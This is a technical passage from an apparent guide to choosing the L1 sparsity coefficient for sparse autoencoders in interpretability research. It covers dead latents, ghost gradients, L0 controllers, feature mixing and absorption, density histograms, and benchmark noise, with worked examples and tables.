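"Ghost gradients", which Anthropic introduced in January 2024, give dead latents a training signal at every step. The training code runs the dead latents through a second pass that replaces the ReLU with an exponential, so each one has a positive output and a gradient. It scales their combined output to half the length of the reconstruction's error vector and adds the mismatch between the two to the loss. This pushes dead latents towards whatever the live ones fail to reconstruct. Few latents stayed dead, and often none did, but training took roughly twice the compute.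 Anthropic thought the extra compute worthwhile because more than half the latents in very large autoencoders could die even with resampling.

Ghost gradients did less well in Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, where autoencoders trained with them typically recovered less of the loss at a given L0 than ones trained with resampling. The team traced part of the problem to the scaling step, which gives each dead latent a larger update when fewer latents are dead. In a wide autoencoder, a single dead latent could get an update orders of magnitude larger than it would if many were dead. Multiplying the extra loss by the fraction of latents that are dead made ghost gradients competitive with resampling on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, but the team saw no compelling reason to switch and kept resampling as its default.

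Anthropic itself favored ghost gradients for only about three months. In February it reported that they had helped greatly on one-layer models but made little difference in early tests on larger ones. In March it wrote that other changes and bug fixes had made several of its earlier improvements redundant. The April recipe uses neither ghost gradients nor resampling. It also removes the constraint on the norms of the decoder's columns and changes the penalty to match, so the low share of dead latents can't be attributed to warm-up alone.

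The recipe also leaves many latents dead at larger widths. Templeton and colleagues used it to train autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, all with λ = 5, and the share of dead latents rose from 2% to 35% to 65%. The widest autoencoder had eight times as many latents as the middle one but only about 4.3 times as many live ones.

If a run has many dead latents despite a warm-up, it makes sense to check its other settings before adding a revival method. Bricken's team associates dead latents with a learning rate that is too high, batches that are too small, repeated data, too many tokens from the same text, and too many training steps.

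### Comparing runs

Training loss is not a suitable criterion for choosing the coefficient λ. For any fixed set of weights, raising λ increases the loss, or leaves it unchanged if no latent is active. The lowest achievable loss therefore can't fall as λ rises, so selecting the run with the lowest loss would favour the smallest coefficient on the grid.

The loss is more useful when λ is held fixed. Templeton and colleagues found that at λ = 5, autoencoders with a lower loss tended to have more interpretable latents, a better L0 and fewer dead latents. They used this loss to choose the learning rate and to divide their computing budget between more latents and longer training. They had little confidence that it was the best measure available, and thought the loss at another coefficient might have been better.

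L0 can be compared across coefficients, but it is unstable. Anthropic's 30% drop in L0, with almost no change in the squared error or the L1 norm, is easy to reproduce on paper. Take a latent at its best strength *f*, with a direction at right angles to the others. Its component along that direction is *f* + λ/2. Switching it off changes its share of the loss by

$$\left(f + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2 - \left[\left(\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2 + \lambda f\right] = f^2 ,$$

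so a latent with a strength of 0.02 is worth only 0.0004.

Now suppose an activation vector has 35 latents with a strength of 5 and 15 with a strength of 0.02, at λ = 5. If the 15 weak latents switch off:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 50 | 35 | −30% |
| L1 norm | 175.3 | 175 | −0.2% |
| Squared error | 312.5 | 314.0 | +0.5% |
| Loss | 1,189.000 | 1,189.006 | +0.0005% |

The loss is almost the same for both versions, so small differences between runs can decide which one training reaches. Raising λ from 5 to 5.04 would also remove all 15. Google DeepMind's team saw the same kind of latent in practice, with many small activations that inflated L0 but contributed little to the reconstruction. It helps to report a second count that ignores activations below a small cut-off, such as 0.1. In this example, that count is 35 with or without those 15.

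Learning rate, width and training length all complicate the step from trial runs to the full run. Bricken's team found that lower learning rates led to a lower loss and more real features when training ran for enough steps. In experiments by Templeton and colleagues, the best learning rate fell roughly as a power of the computing budget, so a full run may need a lower rate than its trials. Lower rates gave a higher L0 in the GELU runs, so the full run's L0 may then be higher than the interpolated value.

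It's harder to say whether width and training length raise or lower L0. Anthropic's 30% drop followed a change in both at once, so it doesn't show the effect of either alone. Bricken and colleagues found that longer training kills more of the latents that fire extremely rarely, but this hardly affects L0, since ten thousand latents that each fire on one token in ten million add only 0.001 to it. It's safest to run the trials at full width and treat the first full run as another measurement.

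### Adjusting λ during training

A controller can replace some of this trial and error by changing λ while the autoencoder trains. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built one for SynthSAEBench to compare different designs at the same L0. The controller multiplies the chosen coefficient by a number *m*, which it updates after every batch.

The L0 of a single batch is noisy, so the controller uses a running average, made of 99% of the previous average and 1% of the new measurement. Writing this average as L̄ and the target as L*, the size of each adjustment is

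$$\Delta = 0.0003 \cdot g \cdot \tanh\left(10\,\frac{|\bar{L} - L^*|}{L^*}\right).$$

The controller multiplies *m* by 1 + Δ if L̄ is above the target and by 1 − Δ if it is below. The tanh function levels off at 1, so no step can change λ by more than 0.03%, however far L0 is from the target. The factor *g* is normally 1, but it drops to 0.01 when a second running average, which tracks changes in L̄, shows that L0 is already moving towards the target. Without that reduction, the controller would keep raising λ while the latents were still responding to earlier increases, and L0 would overshoot. The value of *m* has to stay between 0.01 and 100.

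Suppose the target is 30 and L̄ is 45. The relative error is 0.5, and tanh(5) is 0.9999, so *m* grows by 0.03% per step. At that rate it doubles in about 2,300 steps. If L0 falls as a power of λ with an exponent between 1 and 2, as in Anthropic's runs, lowering L0 from 45 to 30 requires raising λ by 22 to 50%, which takes about 700 to 1,350 steps at full speed.

In practice it will take longer, because the growth of λ slows to 0.0003% per step as soon as L̄ starts to fall. At that rate, doubling λ would take about 231,000 steps, more than the whole run. So λ rises until L0 responds, stays nearly constant while L0 falls, and rises again if L0 stalls above the target. The adjustments also shrink close to the target, to about a third of their maximum size at an L̄ of 31.

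For L1 autoencoders, the controller starts only after the warm-up. L0 is normally too high during the warm-up, so a controller would raise λ faster than the schedule does and undo the schedule's protection of new latents. The learning rate in these runs also falls to zero over the last third of training. Latents respond more and more slowly as it falls, so the controller needs to bring L0 close to the target before the decay starts.

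*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler controller. Its autoencoder compresses a whole step of a language model's written reasoning into one sparse code. At the end of each window of training steps, the controller raises λ by 1% if the average penalty was above its target and lowers it by 1% if it was below, keeping λ within fixed limits. The target is an L1 norm of 10. The L1 norm is steadier than L0, but holding it at 10 won't necessarily give ten active latents.

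A controller reaches a given L0 in one run, while a sweep also shows how reconstruction changes with sparsity, which matters if the right L0 is still uncertain. The two also work well together, because a controller that starts from the interpolated λ has only a small error to correct in the full run. The record of such a run should include the final value of λ*m*, since the coefficient at the end of training is no longer the λ in the configuration file.

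## What a penalty that is too weak or too strong does to the features

A sweep or a controller can bring an autoencoder to almost any L0, but choosing the target L0 is a separate problem. If the penalty is too weak, the autoencoder reconstructs its input very well, but its latents' directions match the underlying features poorly. If the penalty is too strong, weak features disappear and the remaining latents start to mix features that occur together. Reconstruction error does not reliably reveal either problem. Feature absorption, another fault, can occur at any penalty strength.

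### Too weak: accurate copies from poor directions

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* includes a sweep of the L1 coefficient on synthetic data with known features. A toy network compressed 32 features, each absent from 95% of inputs, into 8 dimensions. It represented 22 of the features well and dropped the other ten. Autoencoders with 128 latents then learned to reconstruct the network's activations, with three random seeds for each coefficient. One of the 22 features counts as recovered if some latent's direction has an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it.

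| λ | L0 | Squared error | Share of features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 14.7 | 0.003 | 0.15 ± 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 10.7 | 0.003 | 0.23 ± 0.10 |
| 0.03 | 7.9 | 0.005 | 0.27 ± 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.014 | 0.77 ± 0.11 |

Choosing the coefficient with the lowest reconstruction error would mean using λ = 0.003, the worst of the four. If the features' directions have a length of about one, the activation vectors have a mean squared length of about 0.37, and the error at λ = 0.003 is under 1% of that. But this autoencoder recovers only 15% of the features, hardly better than the 11% or so that 128 random directions in eight dimensions would match above the 0.90 threshold by chance.

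This is possible because so many latents are active. Nine well-placed directions are enough to build any vector in eight dimensions from non-negative strengths, and no vector needs more than eight of them at once. With 11 or 15 latents active, an accurate copy is almost no evidence of where the directions point. Only the penalty can favour one set of directions over another, and a weak penalty barely does so. The codes (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 5) from the earlier example give the same copy, and their losses differ by 2 at λ = 1 but by only 0.006 at λ = 0.003. The same problem applies to Prasanth K's weakest run, which also had more active latents than dimensions.

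The sweep covers only penalties that are too weak. With 32 features that are each present 5% of the time, an average input contains 1.6 features, or 1.1 if we count only the 22 well-represented ones. Even the strongest penalty left L0 at 4.4, well above either number. So the rise in recovery from 0.15 to 0.77 isn't evidence that recovery would keep rising at larger coefficients.

This test also measures only whether a latent's direction matches a feature, not whether the latent fires when the feature is present. In the best TopK autoencoder from the same work, all 22 features had a matching direction, but for two of them the matching latent never fired when the feature was present. Each of those latents pointed away from its feature and fired for an opposite one. The test still counted them as matches because it ignores the sign.

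### Too strong: the threshold removes weak features first

As derived earlier, a latent at its optimal strength lowers the loss on an input by the square of that strength. If the input has a component *a* along the latent's unit-length direction, the optimal strength is *a* − λ/2, which lowers the loss by (*a* − λ/2)². The latent stays off if *a* is below λ/2.

For a feature that is present on a share *p* of inputs, always with strength *a* and at right angles to the others, a dedicated latent lowers the average loss by *p*(*a* − λ/2)². Three invented features show how this changes with λ:

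| Feature | Strength | Share of inputs | Saving at λ = 2 | Saving at λ = 5 | Saving at λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and strong | 10 | 1% | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Common and weak | 3 | 1% | 0.04 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| Rare and strong | 10 | 0.01% | 0.0081 | 0.0056 | 0.0036 |

Raising λ from 2 to 5 removes 94% of the weak feature's saving, and at λ = 8 its latent never fires. The increase from 2 to 5 removes 31% of the saving for both the rare feature and the common feature of equal strength, so the threshold doesn't affect rare features more than equally strong common ones.

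Rare features can also be missing for reasons other than a λ that is too high. Representing a rare feature reduces the average loss only slightly, so an autoencoder with too few latents uses them for common features. A latent for a rare feature also gets few examples from which to learn a direction before the penalty permanently turns it off. Bricken and colleagues kept finding rarer features as they added latents, so a missing rare feature may require a wider autoencoder rather than a smaller λ.

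Real features vary in strength from one token to the next, so a strong penalty usually removes the weak end of a feature's range before it removes the whole feature. If a feature's strength is spread evenly between 0 and 10, a latent trained with λ = 5 misses the weakest quarter of its appearances. The latent is still reliable when it fires.

### Too few active latents: correlated features merge

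In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso studied how too much sparsity also makes latents stop representing single features. They used BatchTopK autoencoders, which let the experimenter set L0 directly, and checked the results with JumpReLU autoencoders. Neither design has an L1 penalty, so the findings apply to λ only through its effect on L0.

Their smallest experiment has five features at right angles, each present on 40% of inputs, so two are active on average. The first feature tends to occur together with each of the other four, which are otherwise unrelated. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions perfectly. The researchers then started another autoencoder at the perfect solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each picked up a positive component of the first. When they made the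 first feature tend to be absent whenever another was present, the four latents picked up a negative component of it instead.

In the paper's example, that could add a meaningless negative amount of "Harry Potter" to a language model latent for French poetry. Such negative correlations are common in language because most topics rarely occur together.

**Why mixing pays.** The paper's worked example has two features of strength 1 at right angles. On 40% of inputs only the first is present, on another 40% both are, and the remaining 20% are empty. Only one latent may fire at a time. Two possible directions for the first latent compare as follows:

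| Latent's direction | Error, first feature alone | Error, both features | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 60:40 mix of the two | 0.308 | 0.077 | 0.154 |

The mixed latent represents neither kind of input exactly, but it cuts the average error by more than half.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved a general version for an autoencoder with no offsets that keeps the *k* strongest latents. Suppose latent *i* fires on some inputs where feature *j* is present but feature *j*'s own latent is not among the *k* strongest. Tilting latent *i*'s direction by a small amount ε towards feature *j* lowers the squared error on those inputs by about 2ε*m*ᵢ*m*ⱼ, where *m*ᵢ and *m*ⱼ are the two features' strengths. On all other inputs, the tilt raises the error by at most an amount proportional to ε². When ε is small enough, the total error falls, so the true directions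 are not even a local minimum of the error.

That formula always favours a positive tilt, so it can't explain the negative components, which probably come from the decoder's offset. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained autoencoders with a single latent on data with two features. The latent learned one feature, and the offset learned the other at a strength of 0.2, which was how often that feature occurred. An offset like this adds the average amount of the missing feature to every copy. When a latent fires on inputs where that feature is usually absent, the copy contains too much of it, and a negative component in the latent's direction removes the excess.

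The main experiment in *Sparse but Wrong* uses the same 50 randomly correlated features as the test of moving L0 during training, with a true L0 of 11. An autoencoder with an L0 of 11 learned all 50 features. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features together, and the latents for the most common features were the worst. At an L0 of 18, the autoencoder learned some degenerate mixtures, but many of its latents were still correct.

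Ordinary comparisons, which plot error against L0, miss the problem because the correct directions can have a higher error. At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, while one that the researchers built from the true directions and held to the same L0 had an error of 4.88.

Too strong an L1 penalty should also encourage latents to mix features, because it leaves gaps in the reconstruction that grow with λ. The effect is probably weaker than with a tight BatchTopK budget. A BatchTopK autoencoder drops even a fairly strong feature when other latents have used up the budget. The whole feature is then missing from the reconstruction, and other latents can reduce the error by supplying part of it. An L1 autoencoder drops a feature only when its component is below λ/2, so less than λ/2 is missing. It also leaves a gap of λ/2 along the direction of every active latent,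 and another latent that often fires at the same time can fill part of that gap by tilting toward that direction.

The experiments in *Feature Hedging* used an L1 penalty, and their results are more complicated. "Hedging" is the name that Chanin and colleagues give to mixing in an autoencoder that has too few latents for all the features. In their single-latent tests, the effect of a stronger penalty depended on how the two features were related:

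| How the second feature relates to the first | What the latent learned | Effect of a stronger L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | First feature only | None needed |
| More likely when the first is present | First plus some of the second | Removed the mixing |
| Less likely when the first is present | First minus some of the second | None |
| Present only when the first is present | First plus some of the second | None |

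In the second row, the positive component makes the latent fire on inputs that contain only the second feature. Those extra firings add to the penalty, so raising λ from 0.001 to 0.1 eliminated the mixing. In the last two rows, the mixing causes no extra firings, so the penalty does not reduce it.

The squared error alone explains how much of the second feature is mixed into the latent in the last row. The first feature was present on 25% of inputs, and the second accompanied it on a fifth of those. The single direction with the smallest squared error contains the second feature at 0.24 times the weight of the first, and the trained latent contained it at about a quarter.

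With two latents for the two features, the autoencoder recovered the merely correlated pairs correctly, so a shortage of latents matters as much as the penalty. Chanin and colleagues measured hedging on Gemma-2-2B by adding 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continuing the training. If an old latent had been representing part of a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent's direction should shift along the new latent's direction. Such shifts appeared at every width from 128 to 65,536 latents and were far larger at 4,096 and below. L0 had a minor effect by comparison. BatchTopK autoencoders hedged more than L1 ones, perhaps because the L1 penalty removes the mixing of positively correlated features.

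### Looking for the right L0 in the decoder

Mixing is detectable even when the true features are unknown. If two latents both contain some of a third feature, their directions overlap more than they otherwise would. If the features are at right angles, two latents that each contain 0.3 of the same extra feature have a cosine similarity of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 instead of zero.

Early versions of *Sparse but Wrong* looked for this trace by projecting activation vectors onto the decoder's directions. Mixed latents respond a little to almost everything, so their projections spread further from zero. The test sorted the projections and took the one at a chosen position, typically about halfway down the list of latents. The L0 that gave the lowest value in a sweep was treated as the best.

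In the version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made a simpler measure the main test. It is the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions. With *m* latents,

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} \big|\cos(d_i, d_j)\big| .$$

To use it, you train autoencoders of the same width at several values of L0, compute $c_{\text{dec}}$ for each, and look for the minimum. An autoencoder with 131,072 latents has 8.6 billion pairs, but a random sample of latents gives a good estimate of the average. The minimum won't be zero, because even random directions in *n* dimensions have an average absolute similarity of about 0.8/√*n*, which is 0.017 for the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B.

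In the experiment with 50 features, the minimum was at the true L0 of 11. The JumpReLU runs gave the same result, and a wide range of their coefficients led to an L0 close to 11. That range is probably narrower for an L1 penalty, because L0 fell steeply with λ in Anthropic's runs.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so the test could only be compared with other signs of quality. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, each with 32,768 latents and 500 million training tokens. At layer 5, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Above that it was nearly flat, with its minimum somewhere in this range. Simple classifiers that used only a few latents also worked best at an L0 of about 200. Results on Llama-3.2-1B were similar, with a clearer minimum. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the minimum was at about 200 for BatchTopK and between 250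 and 300 for JumpReLU.

A single best L0 may not exist. At layer 12, most projections onto the decoder were closer to zero with an L0 of 750 than with an L0 of 200, but a separate group had very large values. The researchers suspect that some latents were firing too often while others were firing too rarely. BatchTopK applies one cutoff to all latents after training, and the right cutoff may differ between them. An L1 penalty has a similar limitation because one λ sets the threshold for every latent.

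Most open autoencoders with a published L0 have an L0 below 100, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider too low. They are cautious about the test, though, and recommend using it alongside other evaluations to rule out an L0 that is clearly too small. They tried it on only a few layers of two small models.

An L0 of 200 is an even weaker recommendation for an L1 autoencoder. L1 codes can contain many weakly active latents, so 200 active latents in an L1 code may carry less information than 200 in a BatchTopK code. If the target does apply, then judging by the slopes in Anthropic's runs, reaching it takes about a half to a quarter of the coefficient that gives an L0 of 50. It makes sense to include a few coefficients in this range in the sweep and check whether $c_{\text{dec}}$ falls.

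### Feature absorption

The worked example of mixing has a better solution than the 60:40 latent. In that example, the second latent was fixed to the second feature, which never occurs alone, so that latent never fired. If the second latent instead points halfway between the two features, it exactly reconstructs the inputs that contain both. The first latent can then return to the first feature and reconstruct the inputs where that feature is alone. The error falls to zero with one latent active at a time, but the first latent now stays off on half the inputs that contain the first feature.

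In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this pattern feature absorption. It arises when one feature, the child, occurs only together with a more general one, the parent. Their example is the word "short", which always starts with S. When absorption occurs, the latent for "short" fires on the word but the "starts with S" latent does not, though people would expect both to fire. The direction of the "short" latent also contains the "starts with S" direction.

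**Why every sparsity penalty favours it.** Suppose the two features are at right angles and have strength 1. The parent is present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, as in a toy experiment from the same paper. The separate solution has one latent for each feature. In the absorbed solution, the second latent points halfway between them, so it needs a strength of √2, or 1.41, to represent "short". With each code at its best strengths for the given λ, the two solutions compare as follows:

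| | Separate latents | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents on "short" | 2 | 1 |
| L1 norm on "short", before the penalty shrinks it | 2 | 1.41 |
| Average L0 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Average loss at λ = 0.1 | 0.029 | 0.026 |
| Average loss at λ = 0.5 | 0.131 | 0.120 |
| Average loss at λ = 1.5 | 0.281 | 0.265 |

No value of λ gives the separate solution a lower loss than the absorbed one. At λ = 0 the two are tied, because both reconstruct every input perfectly. For any λ between 0 and 2, the absorbed solution's loss is lower by 0.029λ − 0.0125λ². Above λ = 2 the threshold exceeds 1, so the latents for single features stay off, but the combined latent can still fire until λ reaches 2.83.

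A penalty on the number of active latents also favours absorption, because absorption leaves one fewer latent active each time "short" appears. A TopK autoencoder can use the freed slot for another latent.

The encoder can do this in one pass. With inputs written as (parent, child), the first latent can have encoder weights (1, −1) and the second (0, 1.41). Before any offsets, an S-word other than "short" has input (1, 0) and code (1, 0), while "short" has input (1, 1) and code (0, 1.41). The first latent's decoder direction is still purely "starts with S", so inspecting only the decoder would not reveal that the latent fails to fire on "short".

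In the toy experiment, an L1 autoencoder with four latents was trained on four features with a coefficient of 0.00003. It learned all four when they were independent, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only with another, even though the penalty was far too small to change the strengths noticeably.

In a Gemma Scope autoencoder for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, one latent fires on most words beginning with S but not on "short". A different latent fires on variants of "short". Chanin and colleagues compared both latents to a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect the first letter. The "short" latent contained about a fifth as much of the probe's direction as the main latent but fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Switching it off sharply reduced the model's ability to name the first letter of "short", but had no significant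 effect when the researchers first removed the probe's direction from it. The "short" latent was therefore supplying the first-letter information that the main latent supplies for most other words beginning with S.

"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every autoencoder tested, including L1 autoencoders for small Qwen and Llama models. Its measure probably underestimates absorption because it counts only cases where the main latents are completely off and one other latent clearly dominates.

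Tuning λ does not remove absorption. In the Gemma Scope autoencoders, absorption was more common when L0 was lower and when there were more latents. A smaller λ raises L0 and can therefore reduce absorption, but it brings back the problems of a weak penalty. First-letter latents in autoencoders with a high L0 fired on most of the right words but also on many wrong ones, while those in autoencoders with a low L0 missed more of the right words and fired on fewer wrong ones. Using fewer latents also reduces absorption but increases hedging. A latent that seems to detect something should be checked on examples where it ought to fire, because its strongest activations don't show what it misses.

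Feature splitting resembles absorption but does less harm. One Gemma Scope autoencoder has one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l. Together they cover the letter, and a person can find both. With absorption, a latent that seems to represent the whole concept misses some cases, which may be spread across hundreds of latents for particular words.

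The penalty may also merge features that aren't parent and child. Bricken and colleagues found hundreds of latents for "the" in different contexts, such as physics and mathematics. Separate latents for the word and the topic would be more natural, but each "the" would then need two active latents instead of one, so they suspected that the L1 penalty might be pushing too far towards sparsity. They also thought the language model itself probably combines word and topic to some extent, because a dedicated feature for "the" in physics allows sharper predictions of the next word. The autoencoder's latents alone can't show which explanation is right.

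### Reading the density histogram

L0 is an average, so it doesn't show how activity is divided among latents. Bricken and colleagues therefore also looked at density, the share of tokens on which a latent is active. For each autoencoder, they plotted a histogram of the latents' densities on a logarithmic scale, which they found useful for comparing settings quickly.

The densities of all latents add up to L0. In an autoencoder with 131,072 latents and an L0 of 50, the average density is about 0.0004, meaning the average latent fires on about one token in 2,600. Raising λ until L0 halves also halves that average. When the penalty is very weak, some latents fire on a large share of tokens.

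Many of the histograms for the one-layer model had two peaks. In one example, the left peak was the cluster of uninterpretable latents mentioned earlier, which fired on about one token in ten million. Latents in the right peak fired on about one in 100,000, and almost all of them were interpretable. Bricken and colleagues called the left group the ultralow density cluster and considered it a result of how the autoencoder was trained rather than a property of the language model.

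In Neel Nanda's replication on another one-layer model, more than half of the latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and nearly all of these rare latents had almost the same encoder direction. On one input, 95% of the rare latents fired together. The shared direction reappeared with other random seeds, but he couldn't interpret it. When he trained an autoencoder that had to avoid it, a new cluster formed around a different direction.

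Copying a cutoff from one study to another is risky. Nanda's cutoff of one token in 10,000 would have discarded the good latents in the earlier example, which fired on one token in 100,000. It is safer to plot the histogram of firing frequencies, find the gap, and inspect a sample of latents from each side.

In small experiments, the good and bad latents often formed completely separate groups, but the groups tended to overlap when the autoencoder had many latents and a large λ. This is probably because a strong penalty makes good latents fire less often and extra latents pick up rarer features, so the good group spreads towards the bad one. Bricken and colleagues could still tell the groups apart by also measuring each latent's encoder offset and the dot product of its encoder and decoder vectors.

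The histogram needs a lot of data. A latent with a density of one in ten million fires about ten times in 100 million tokens. In a sample of one million tokens, it has a 90% chance of never firing and so looking dead.

### Symptoms and likely causes

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly perfect copies, with L0 close to or above the number of dimensions | λ far too small | Whether the latents become easier to interpret at a much larger λ |
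| Average similarity between decoder directions rises as L0 falls | λ too large, so latents mix features | Whether the similarity drops at a smaller λ |
| Average similarity between decoder directions rises as L0 rises | λ too small | Whether the similarity drops at a larger λ |
| A latent fires only on the strongest examples of a concept | Threshold of λ/2 too high | Whether the missed examples have small components along its direction |
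| A latent misses particular words, even clear examples | Feature absorption | Whether another latent fires there and contains the first one's direction |
| A latent's direction contains a negative amount of an unrelated concept | L0 too low, or too few latents | Whether the direction shifts when the autoencoder gets more latents |
| Rare features are missing, but common ones of similar strength are present | Too few latents, or latents that died early | The share of live latents, and a wider autoencoder |
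| A separate group of extremely rare, uninterpretable latents | Training artefact | The warm-up, the learning rate and the length of training |
| The good and bad groups overlap in the density histogram | Large λ combined with many latents | Encoder offsets, and dot products of encoder and decoder vectors |
| The right latents fire, but too weakly | Shrinkage, which any L1 penalty causes | Whether larger strengths for the same latents reduce the error |

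## Choosing the final coefficient from the trained runs

Removing the obviously faulty runs from a sweep usually leaves several usable ones. Training metrics can't be used to choose the best of these, because each metric changes with λ in a predictable direction whether or not the latents improve. Lowering λ normally reduces reconstruction error and increases loss recovered, while raising it lowers L0. The training loss isn't comparable between coefficients either, so Anthropic selects the coefficients that give the most useful latents for later analysis.

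### The curve of L0 against loss recovered

The standard plot has one point per run, with L0 on the horizontal axis and loss recovered on the vertical. It makes bad runs easy to spot. If one run has a higher L0 than another but recovers less of the loss, something other than λ, such as the learning rate, probably went wrong.

In a well-behaved sweep no run beats another on both measures, so the plot gives no reason to prefer any point on the curve. A tempting rule is to take the bend, where extra latents stop buying much accuracy. Anthropic's runs show why this is unreliable:

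| Site | Change in L0 | Points of loss recovered per extra latent | Points per doubling of L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, MLP | 20 to 39 | 0.27 | 5.3 |
| | 39 to 100 | 0.03 | 1.4 |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 9 to 33 | 0.27 | 3.4 |
| | 33 to 82 | 0.11 | 4.1 |

The MLP curve bends at an L0 of 39 on both linear and logarithmic axes. The residual-stream curve bends at 33 on a linear axis, but on a logarithmic axis the bend disappears and the curve gets slightly steeper.

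The curve also doesn't show what the latents mean. In the SAEBench paper, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder could reconstruct its input perfectly with an L0 of 1 and still offer no insight. They call the curve "necessary but not sufficient".

### Counting bits

Bricken and colleagues spent a long time looking for a single number to guide them, as test loss does in ordinary machine learning. They tried the total information of the autoencoder and the data, on the idea that the best decomposition takes the fewest bits to describe. This measure generally did not correlate with sparsity or with how interpretable the latents seemed. For example, a run with an L0 in the hundreds and a low reconstruction error could need fewer bits than a sparser run with a higher error.

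The team resorted to four guides: reading latents by hand, the density histogram, the reconstruction error, and toy models with known features. Even reading by hand was difficult, because some latents that seemed meaningless at first made sense on closer inspection.

A year later, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, returned to the idea but compared only autoencoders with the same reconstruction error. Imagine sending activation vectors to somebody who already has the decoder. Each message must name the active latents and give their strengths. With *D* latents and *B* bits per strength, the length of a message is at most about

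$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D) .$$

For a published GPT-2 autoencoder with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per strength, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 raw activation values at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits. For the sparse extreme, an autoencoder with a separate latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, the paper gives 13,993 bits. It gets that figure by multiplying the 7 bits for the strength by the 1,999 bits for naming the latent, but the formula adds them, which gives 2,006. The published autoencoder still needs the fewest bits, but its advantage over the sparse extreme is much smaller than the paper reports. The comparison also favors the published autoencoder because it explains only 93% of the variance, while the paper treats the other two codes as lossless.

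Ayonrinde and colleagues' main test of the method used images of handwritten digits. They trained autoencoders with various widths and sparsities, kept a set with equal test error, and looked for the one that gave the shortest description. Narrow autoencoders with a high L0 had latents for small fragments of digits. Wide ones with a low L0 had latents that resembled whole digits from the dataset. The shortest description came from an autoencoder in between, whose latents looked like pen strokes that several digits share.

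Counting bits can also discourage needless splitting. Suppose two features are each present on 10% of inputs, and an autoencoder can add a third latent for inputs that contain both. The third latent always lowers L0, but it shortens the description only if the two features occur together often enough:

| Both features present | L0 without and with the third latent | Bits without and with it |
|---|---|---|
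| 1% of inputs (independent) | 0.20, 0.19 | 0.938, 0.954 |
| 8% of inputs | 0.20, 0.12 | 0.938, 0.685 |

Counting bits doesn't help much in choosing λ from a sweep at a fixed width. Every active latent adds the same number of bits to the bound, so ranking runs by bits is the same as ranking them by L0. At 7 bits per activation strength, Anthropic's three runs on the one-layer MLP need 2,391, 928 and 482 bits at λ = 2, 5 and 10. Choosing the run with the fewest bits therefore means choosing the strongest penalty, unless someone first decides how much error is acceptable, which is the original problem.

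The bound is more useful when width varies too. Going from 25,000 to 50,000 latents raises the description length of each active latent from 21.6 to 22.6 bits, so at the same error, the wider autoencoder has a shorter description only if its L0 is at least 4.4% lower. Ayonrinde and colleagues did not test their criterion for choosing among language-model autoencoders.

### Benchmark scores at different values of L0

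SAEBench instead evaluates autoencoders on tasks. Its main results come from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using autoencoders with about 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) measured the noise in such scores by evaluating one Gemma Scope autoencoder five times with different random seeds. The last column below shows how far apart two scores from single evaluations must be before the difference is unlikely (at the 95% level) to be evaluation noise.

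| Test | What the tester does | L0 with the best scores | Smallest reliable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretation | Has a language model describe a latent, then predict which passages activate it | Low | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing | Trains a classifier for a labelled concept on a single latent | Often moderate | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal | Zeroes latents for gender to repair a profession classifier that relies on gender | Often moderate | 0.031 (10 latents) |
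| Targeted probe perturbation | Zeroes latents for one class and checks that classifiers for other classes still work | Above 400 | 0.083 (50 latents) |
| RAVEL | Edits latents so that the model places Paris in Japan but still has its people speaking French | Above 400 | 0.004 |
| Absorption | Counts how far other latents take over from a first-letter latent | High | – |
| Loss recovered | Replaces the activations with copies | High | – |

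No L0 is best on every test. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise, but that range comes from seven designs together, and the L1 autoencoders differed from the rest on sparse probing. With an L0 above 200, they had the best single-latent scores of any design. The compromise range may therefore be too low for L1 autoencoders, whose weak activations inflate L0. Results on tests with labelled concepts also looked substantially different on the much smaller Pythia-160M, perhaps because that model represents professions and spelling less well.

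In automated interpretation, the language model sees 14 passages for each latent, ten chosen at random and four where the latent fires. If the latent doesn't fire on any of the random passages, answering "no" every time scores 0.71. The average score for Chanin's Gemma Scope autoencoder, 0.84, is only 0.13 above that baseline.

Small differences in score between coefficients may be only noise. Two neighbouring coefficients whose single-latent probing scores differ by 0.02 are tied. For targeted probe perturbation with 50 latents, the smallest reliable difference is 0.083, which is almost as large as the autoencoder's score of 0.094.

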